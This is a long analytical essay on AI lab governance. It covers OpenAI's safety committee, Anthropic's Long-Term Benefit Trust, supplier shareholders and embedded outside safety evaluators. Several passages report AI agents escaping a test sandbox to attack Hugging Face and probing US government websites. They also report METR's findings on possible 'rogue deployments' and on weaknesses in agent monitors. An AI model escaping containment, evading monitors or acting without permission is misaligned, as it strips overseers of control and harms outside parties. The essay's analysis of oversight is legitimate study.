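Fortune's sources also said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. If OpenAI's capacity in July 2023 was 100 units a year, the promise could have meant 20 units every year, or 20 units in total over four years, an average of 5 a year. If capacity then quadrupled, 20 units a year would be 5 per cent of the total, and 5 units would be little more than 1 per cent. Under the second reading, most of the units could also arrive in the fourth year, so a manager could turn down a request in the first year and still say that the company would keep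 its promise.

Even a precise promise would have been hard to enforce. OpenAI made its promise in a public announcement, not in a contract with someone who could sue. The team had no chips of its own, and no outsider checked what it received. It could only threaten to leave, which would have stopped its own research but not ChatGPT. Most of the benefit of that research was years away and would go to people outside the company, so a manager short of chips had a strong incentive to serve the product teams first.

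Employees' shares in OpenAI, which had helped unite the staff in November 2023, also gave unhappy safety researchers a reason to leave quietly. Vox reported in May 2024 that the company's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising it and put their vested shares at risk if they did. OpenAI dropped these terms after the report.

Within weeks of dissolving the team, OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, reported that Altman would lead it and that it would make recommendations. A committee that can only advise, and is led by the executive whose decisions it reviews, is a weak check. Altman left the committee that September (Fortune, 2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and it gained the authority to delay launches.

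### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI then wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent a year reviewing the plan and agreed in October 2025 not to oppose it, in return for written commitments. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion, or 26 per cent of the company.

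Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, not from that stake. As long as the Foundation keeps these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or let other shareholders vote on directors.

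On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee belongs to the Foundation, whose contract with the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but attends all board meetings and receives the same information as the directors. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

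These powers are harder to abolish than the AGI panel, which Microsoft and OpenAI dropped by mutual agreement. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But the Foundation's board can give up its special shares, and it need only notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum also does not protect other contributors to OpenAI's models. A data supplier or deployer who thinks the company has treated them unfairly gets no help from the committee, because its only concern is the mission.

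### Directors on both boards

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, audited OpenAI's compliance in September 2026 and found that every one of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Most of the directors who vote on whether to replace the company's board members are therefore voting on their own seats.

The critics counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. D'Angelo's case is the most troubling. He sits on the safety committee and runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, so his own company has to wait for any model the committee holds back.

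The Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, so a delay that cost shareholders $1 billion would cost the Foundation $260 million. Unlike Rajan and Zingales's neutral outsider, it gains as a shareholder when the company spends less on everyone else. Its directors have to ignore this financial interest on questions of safety, but Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for those who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

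The attorneys general had asked that, within one year, the OpenAI Foundation have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, including the chair of the safety committee, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). About a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

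Christiano appears to be more independent than most of his colleagues. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. In a reply that seems to be his, he added that he owns no OpenAI equity. Some AI safety researchers still objected, and one argued that ties to OpenAI had led researchers, including Christiano, to act with less integrity. Christiano had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left and had not discussed it publicly before.

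After Christiano's arrival, nine of the eleven Foundation directors sit on both boards. Fortune (2025) reported that the safety committee had four members in late 2025. If nobody has left since, Kolter and Christiano are two of its five members.

### Has the committee stopped anything?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding vision. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the court dismissed Musk's claims, but the trial revealed facts that OpenAI had not published. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter as saying the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its requests for more data had delayed a release on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted.

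The delays show that the committee does more than read reports. But Kolter's quoted testimony does not reveal which models it delayed, for how long or why, and the lack of resistance from the company could also mean that the committee asks only for delays that are easy to accept. Nothing public suggests that the committee has ever overruled Altman, who under OpenAI's internal policy normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

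A delay is also much easier to impose than a dismissal. In the earlier example, staff would leave together for jobs worth 6 if they expected their shares to fall from 10 to nothing. If a month's delay cuts the shares to 9, they do better to stay, even if they could easily coordinate. The committee's narrower power may therefore be easier to use than the board's, provided the committee asks for delays and not for something the staff would see as the end of the company.

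In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required".

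OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) on its latest models for two weeks. It attributed the pause to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, had committed the company to pausing at that level. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

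The new safeguards also show a better way to secure compute for safety than promising it to a team, as happened with Superalignment. Once a model is capable enough, OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, and it estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the work it covers. A team that wants to train a model therefore has to find the compute for monitoring too, whereas Superalignment had to ask for chips and wait for an answer.

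Another agent reached the live internet on 20 September through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. The pause ended on 1 October.

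No public evidence shows that the committee ordered, requested or approved either pause. OpenAI's two posts about the summer pause do not mention the committee, and the statement IANS quoted describes the September pause as the company's own decision. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee may have acted in private, since its two formal requests for delays became public only through a trial.

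It may also lack the means to act quickly. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum does require the company to provide the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about how much that is. Taylor, who chairs that board, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

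The committee's authority is also least clear during development, when the incidents of 2026 began. Its mandate covers both development and release, but the only drastic step specified in the memorandum is halting a release. One reader of Christiano's statement objected that most of the danger comes from training and internal use, before release. Halting a training run might count as one of the "mitigation measures" the committee can require, but OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle this. In August it restarted its largest run without saying whether the committee had agreed.

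## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its supplier shareholders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. It has seats for five trustees, who are not on the board and have no financial interest in Anthropic. At OpenAI, most of the people who choose the company's directors are directors themselves. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, seven companies from its supply chain bought $26 billion of non-voting shares, so the trustees now choose most of the board of a company partly owned by its suppliers.

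### How the Trust chooses the board

Like OpenAI's company, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic noted when it described the Trust in 2023, so the public can do little about a director who neglects its interests. Anthropic responded by creating the Trust as a new kind of shareholder, which votes but has no financial interest in the company's profits.

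The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which elected one of five directors at first and more as time passed and the company raised money, according to the lawyers who designed the arrangement for Anthropic (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). By early October 2026 the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), names the directors in three of those seats: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat was vacant.

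Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting the directors and the chief executive, and each serves a one-year term. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed four trustees on 26 October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
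- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

The fifth seat was empty. Only Shah remains from the original five, who also included Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's safety committee.

The trustees must receive advance notice of certain major actions by the board. They can also ask Anthropic for any information reasonably needed for their purpose, although the company may refuse requests that would expose customers' secrets or require clearly unreasonable effort. Anthropic says they also advise its leaders on critical decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus for the share offering explicitly denies them authority over daily management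 and strategy.

Trustees who thought a model too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Advance notice helps most with slow decisions such as a merger, because the trustees can remove directors before the vote. They would have far less time to act on a release planned for the following week.

The trustees had the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but with one seat vacant, they had not yet done so. Of the six sitting directors, the Trust had elected three and other shareholders had elected three. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the final say if the board had split along those lines. The trustees could gain a majority by filling the vacant seat.

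### What the listing changed

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, contains the final terms. They divide the shares into five classes to separate voting rights from financial interests.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
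| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The directors whom the Trust does not choose are elected in general votes, so the Trust and the founders can together fill the entire board. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares had elected a director of their own.

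The founders keep their 50.1 per cent even if they give away nearly all their other shares. Lichtenberg reports that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price, still a large stake for people who help decide whether to delay a profitable product.

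If no majority of the founders agrees, their special share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an investor could not replace all the elected directors at one meeting. The Trust's share does not expire.

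The listing also changed who can overrule the trustees. Under the terms described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose as the Trust gained power. Reports before the listing put that majority at 85 per cent. In October, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. Rijo notes that Anthropic published the agreement with its prospectus later that month. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

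On that reading, the important check on the trustees now comes from inside the company. Public investors could not easily impose one alone. For example, if the old 85 per cent threshold applied to general votes, they could not reach it without the founders, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9 per cent of the votes.

Giving employees a vote formalizes a power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023, when they threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board gave way. Rijo reports that Anthropic employees lose their Class E shares, and so their votes, if they join a competitor. The employees might protect the Trust, because on Mowshowitz's reading the founders need their support to overrule it. But employees who own ordinary shares also lose money when a launch is delayed, so a dispute over an expensive delay could unite them with the founders, much as OpenAI's staff united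 behind Altman.

### How suppliers became shareholders

Anthropic's suppliers have often invested in the company while selling to it. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic, for its part, promised to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which uses Nvidia's chips.

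Anthropic gained more supplier shareholders when it listed. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold about 313 million Class N shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, the chip designer AMD, the memory maker Micron and TSMC Partners, an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They paid $83 a share, the same price as the public. The shares amount to a little under 2 per cent of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figure of 846.8 million shares for 5 per cent. Amazon did not take part but already held Class N stock.

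| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Investment or financing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Chips and cloud capacity, for at least $121.3 billion | Class N shares; can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets |
| Amazon | Cloud capacity, for at least $110.0 billion | Class N shares and notes; stake limited to 12% |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity, for at least $44.9 billion | Class N shares |
| Broadcom | Leased chip equipment | Class N shares; up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent |
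| Nvidia | Chips, partly through cloud companies | Class N shares |

The figures for the minimum payments come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic owes these payments whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), Anthropic can end the three cloud contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it, and can drop some of Microsoft's capacity if it is not delivered. AIStockWire counts $671.5 billion of signed compute contracts for Anthropic and classes about two-thirds of that as non-cancelable.

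These contracts largely solve the suppliers' hold-up problem. In the earlier example, a compute provider refused to build an expensive cluster because the lab could force down the price afterwards. A lab cannot do this if it must pay a fixed minimum. The risk moves to Anthropic, which has to pay for capacity it may not need. So far this has worked in Anthropic's favour, because its revenue has grown faster than its bills. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that compute and infrastructure cost about twice the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55 per cent of revenue, or about $9 billion, a year later.

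Broadcom goes further and lends Anthropic the rent through notes that Anthropic issues. Rijo reports that the notes carry interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", and that Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion bill left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Broadcom is thus a landlord, a lender and a shareholder, and these roles can conflict. As a shareholder it might accept a delay that made Anthropic more valuable in the long run, but as a lender it wants to be sure of repayment.

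Owning shares in Anthropic gives a supplier little reason to charge it less. If Amazon held 12 per cent, the most it may own, each extra dollar Anthropic paid it would cost Amazon at most about 12 cents as a shareholder and bring in a full dollar as a seller. A supplier with a stake in the total can therefore have a much larger stake in how it is divided. None of these companies would pass the first test of impartiality for mediating over the price of compute.

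Outsiders also can't easily check whether a price is fair. Anthropic redacted the prices of Google's and Broadcom's chip systems, the revenue targets attached to Google's money and the units of capacity attached to Amazon's. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings to the US securities regulator during the year. Only four of eighteen supply, investment and hosting relationships were named on both sides. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. A trustee can ask to see the contracts, but a public shareholder, a data supplier or a small customer has to rely on these filings.

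### Could a supplier influence the board?

Suppliers cannot elect directors with their Class N shares. These shares generally convert to Class A shares when a supplier sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, but that buyer only joins the holders who share 49.9 per cent of the vote. Suppliers do not appoint trustees either. By the second test, which concerns appointment, the Trust is better protected from large investors than an ordinary board would be.

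A supplier could threaten to withhold compute, but this would be risky. A cloud company that stopped delivering would lose the payments it expected, and a material breach would free Anthropic to take its business elsewhere. Anthropic buys from several competing suppliers, so none of them can easily paralyse it, as Altman once said Microsoft could do to OpenAI. The threat is stronger when Anthropic wants a new contract, because a supplier can refuse to sign one without breaching the old one. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has ordered.

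Supply and funding terms can also discourage a safety decision without any threat. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, or a profit of about $1.8 billion. If the directors held back a model and lost a fifth of one quarter's revenue, revenue would fall by $3.4 billion while fixed compute bills stayed the same. If no other costs fell, the profit would become a loss of about $1.5 billion.

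Anthropic could afford to lose that revenue, since it received about $117.6 billion, before expenses, from the listing and the sale to its suppliers. But if the delay also made it miss a revenue target on which Google's $30 billion depended, the funding at risk would be almost nine times the lost revenue. Losing that funding would hurt less than losing the same amount of income, because Anthropic would not have to give Google anything in return. Still, the target would be a reason against the delay even if nobody at Google contacted a trustee. The targets are blacked out, so outsiders cannot tell how often a cautious decision would bring Anthropic close to missing one.

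### Ben & Jerry's and the guardian who does too much

The law scholars Fried and Reiter have warned about the opposite danger, that a guardian might ignore costs. In a May 2026 paper, which Fortune (2026) covered, they used the example of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's to argue that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little.

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Under the merger agreement, an independent board kept responsibility for the ice cream maker's social mission, while Unilever controlled its finances and operations. The independent directors did not answer to Unilever for profits. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Its Israeli licensee sold there as well as in Israel, and Ben & Jerry's said it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

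Several American states with laws against boycotts of Israel responded by selling Unilever's securities or no longer buying them. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the licensee, which allowed the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently in both Israel and the West Bank, although the independent directors had wanted to end sales in the territories. The directors sued but failed to get an injunction, and the two sides settled that December.

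The case shows a weakness in the first test of impartiality. A guardian with no stake in the profits is hard to tempt with them, but also has no financial reason to care how much profit a decision destroys. Suppose a decision does good that the guardian values at 5 and costs the owners 100. A guardian who considers only the mission will approve it. Rajan and Zingales's outsider, who holds 1 per cent of the total, would lose 1 and might approve it too. A stake large enough to change the guardian's mind would also give the guardian a reason to put profit first when lives were at risk.

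Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design to OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust. They think this power leaves the conflict between mission and profit in place but gives investors a remedy if the trustees go badly wrong. Without such a remedy, investors may try to get around the guardian, as Unilever did. Fortune's article includes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their 2025 agreement if OpenAI's structure lowered the price of its shares in a listing.

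Investors' power to remove trustees can also keep the trustees from doing their job. Suppose two decisions each cost investors 100, but one prevents public harm of 5 and the other prevents harm of 1,000. Investors who consider only their own losses will want to remove the trustees in both cases. Trustees who expect this will hesitate most over the decisions that cost investors the most, including some that Anthropic created the Trust to make. A high threshold for removal helps if some investors can tell the two cases apart. If removal requires 85 per cent of the votes, holders of just over 15 per cent could block it. They might do so because they believe the trustees' warning or expect the disaster to harm them too.

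If the founders and employees now hold the decisive power, as Mowshowitz concluded, Fried and Reiter's argument needs adjusting. Founders and employees know far more than most investors about whether a model is dangerous, so they are better placed to recognise a mistaken intervention. But they are also the people whose work the trustees would be criticising. They also may not protect investors from every kind of excess, because founders who share the trustees' mission could tolerate costs that ordinary shareholders would reject.

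The comparison with Ben & Jerry's has limits, because Anthropic's trustees cannot refuse to renew a licence or cancel a product. They can only change the directors, who must consider shareholders' interests as well as the mission. This makes a costly gesture less likely. Acting through the board also makes the Trust harder to bypass. Unilever could sell the Israeli business without the independent directors' consent, but Anthropic's board would probably have to approve any comparable sale, and the Trust elects most of that board. I therefore expect the Trust to err more often by acting too rarely or too late than by doing too much.

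### The case for the Trust

The Trust protects Anthropic most strongly against a buyer who wants to change the company, which is the threat behind the theory of amoral drift. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) gives the example of Twitter. Law professor Stavros Gadinis said its directors would have breached their duties by rejecting Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A bidder who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still not control the founders' 50.1 per cent or the Trust's majority of the board. Directors who know this have less reason to cut safety work to keep the share price up.

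Because the trustees choose their own successors, they could gradually fill the Trust with people who think as they do. Trustees serve one-year terms, so the other trustees can regularly replace them, and Morley and colleagues add that the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can go to court to enforce the Trust's terms. Neither safeguard gives the public a way to challenge the trustees for being too timid.

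The trustees' expertise is a more immediate concern. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The present trustees know about global health, national security, central banking and physics. That may be enough to choose sensible directors, but they need to understand what Anthropic's models can do to know when to remove one. When the prospectus appeared, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, neither of whom made his career in AI research. Outside evaluators such as METR, which has staff inside Anthropic, could supply some of the missing knowledge if their findings reach the trustees in time.

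The Trust is independent of investors, but its control of most of the board also lets Anthropic give its managers a say in choosing directors. Because of that control, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee.

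Even well-informed trustees would struggle to tell whether the directors were serving the mission. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Directors could defend a risky launch by arguing that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to influence how others build AI, or defend a delay by pointing to the danger. Macey's objection to boards with several goals applies here, because a mission that can justify either decision gives the trustees little ground for dismissing a director.

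### A guardian for outsiders

Anthropic created the Trust to protect its mission, and its 2023 explanation shows why it did not design the Trust as a mediator. Anthropic reasoned that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect what they give and receive. The general public has no contract with Anthropic and cannot charge it for the harm its models might do. The trustees were supposed to make the directors take account of the public.

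Blair and Stout start from the opposite assumption, that contributors often cannot protect themselves by contract. Each assumption fits some of Anthropic's partners. Google and Amazon obtained promises of at least $231 billion between them, and they can measure the computing capacity they deliver. A small company that has built its product around Claude is much more exposed. If Anthropic doubled its prices to cover its cloud bills, the company could lose most of what it had invested, but the public might hardly notice, so the trustees would have no obvious reason to step in.

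Anthropic's directors must consider everyone materially affected by the company's conduct, which could include that customer. But the customer has no board seat, no vote and no power to sue the directors, and it cannot bring the dispute to the Trust.

Judging the Trust by the six tests is an interpretation, because Anthropic does not present it as a mediating body. It would do well on stake and appointment, since the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and no supplier chooses them. It would fail on authority, because the trustees cannot set prices, divide income or decide who may use the model weights, although the directors they elect can do all three. A board chosen this way might mediate fairly if its charter gave contributors a right to be heard.

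Anthropic would take a risk by also asking the Trust to settle how much Google or Broadcom should earn. Its suppliers now have little to gain from influencing who becomes a trustee, because the trustees have no say over the price of compute. With that added task, each appointment could be worth billions of dollars to the suppliers, and the body meant to protect the public would become a target for the companies with the most money to spend on influencing it.

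## Outside safety evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee get much of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. In the second half of 2026 both companies let outside evaluators work on their premises and study unreleased models and internal records. Anthropic admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, with Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for deception and similar behaviour, and with Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model.

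### Contributor and judge

An evaluator contributes to a lab's work as well as judging it. According to METR's summaries of the tests, its staff found weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, giving the labs a chance to fix them. METR also tells the public whether the labs' safety claims are sound.

The evaluator can't examine an unreleased model without the lab's permission, and usually also needs the lab's computers and help from its staff. If the lab withdraws access, the evaluator loses what it invested specifically in the project. The lab needs the evaluator's credibility, because readers discount what a company writes about its own products. This gives a respected evaluator some bargaining power. But the lab would gain most from an evaluator that had a reputation for strictness and was lenient when it mattered.

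For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models and private information about how they used AI. No company could block the report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR wrote that its reliance on good relationships with the companies influenced this design and made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not very relevant to its main assessment. One reader commented that the evaluator needs its relationship with the company more than the company needs the evaluation.

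The report was still critical. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those deployments hard to shut down.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Working inside a lab makes evaluators better informed, which is one of the two qualities Holmström and Tirole wanted in an arbitrator, but it probably also creates more of these ties.

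### The terms at each lab

In September 2026, the chief executives of both labs promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic comes closer to keeping that promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower publishing rights.

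OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its earlier account of external testing. The agreements described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* go further by covering training and internal use as well as models about to be released. Each assessor has its own terms.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its assessors |
|---|---|---|
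| Access | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions for each assessor |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None for METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
| Publication | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay; Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |
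| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Disputes | METR may publicly criticise a redaction | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and its safety committee |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026). METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

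*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the company ignored a warning sign during training, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could not repeat the engineer's claim. It could report that OpenAI refused a confirmation and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

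Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement. The right is useful, but readers who learn that something is missing still can't tell whether it was a trade secret or a serious failure.

Publication limits are strictest for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will study at least one such model but may publish results only about released ones. A lab can run an internal model for months with access to the lab's own systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, and it can complain directly to the committee about access or redactions.

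This could matter more than the public report. The committee has the authority to delay a release but few staff of its own, while the assessors have staff and information but no authority. Together they might be a much stronger check than either alone. For that to happen, the committee's part-time members would have to read the findings closely, and the assessors would need enough access to know what to tell them.

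OpenAI controls that access. It approves which Transluce employees may take part, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more information, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In its part of the pilot, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It has more freedom than Transluce because it will set its own priorities, but only for that run.

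NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met its pledge but welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which may suggest independence. But an evaluator that might later accept such an offer has a strong reason not to offend the buyer. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, which can reduce this problem for individual staff.

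*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before they become public. This delay can be legitimate, because publishing a security flaw immediately could help an attacker. But it could also let a lab launch a model before customers learn about a weakness, so its length should depend on how long the repair takes, not on the launch date.

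Neither lab gives its evaluators the security of tenure that a judge has. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke METR's role whenever it likes. OpenAI does not need to dismiss its assessors, because their pilots expire. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second.

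### What METR has found at Anthropic

The best evidence about how an embedded evaluator behaves comes from METR's work on how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, conducted about fifteen staff interviews and had access to internal data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

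METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would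 have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to publish a revised version.

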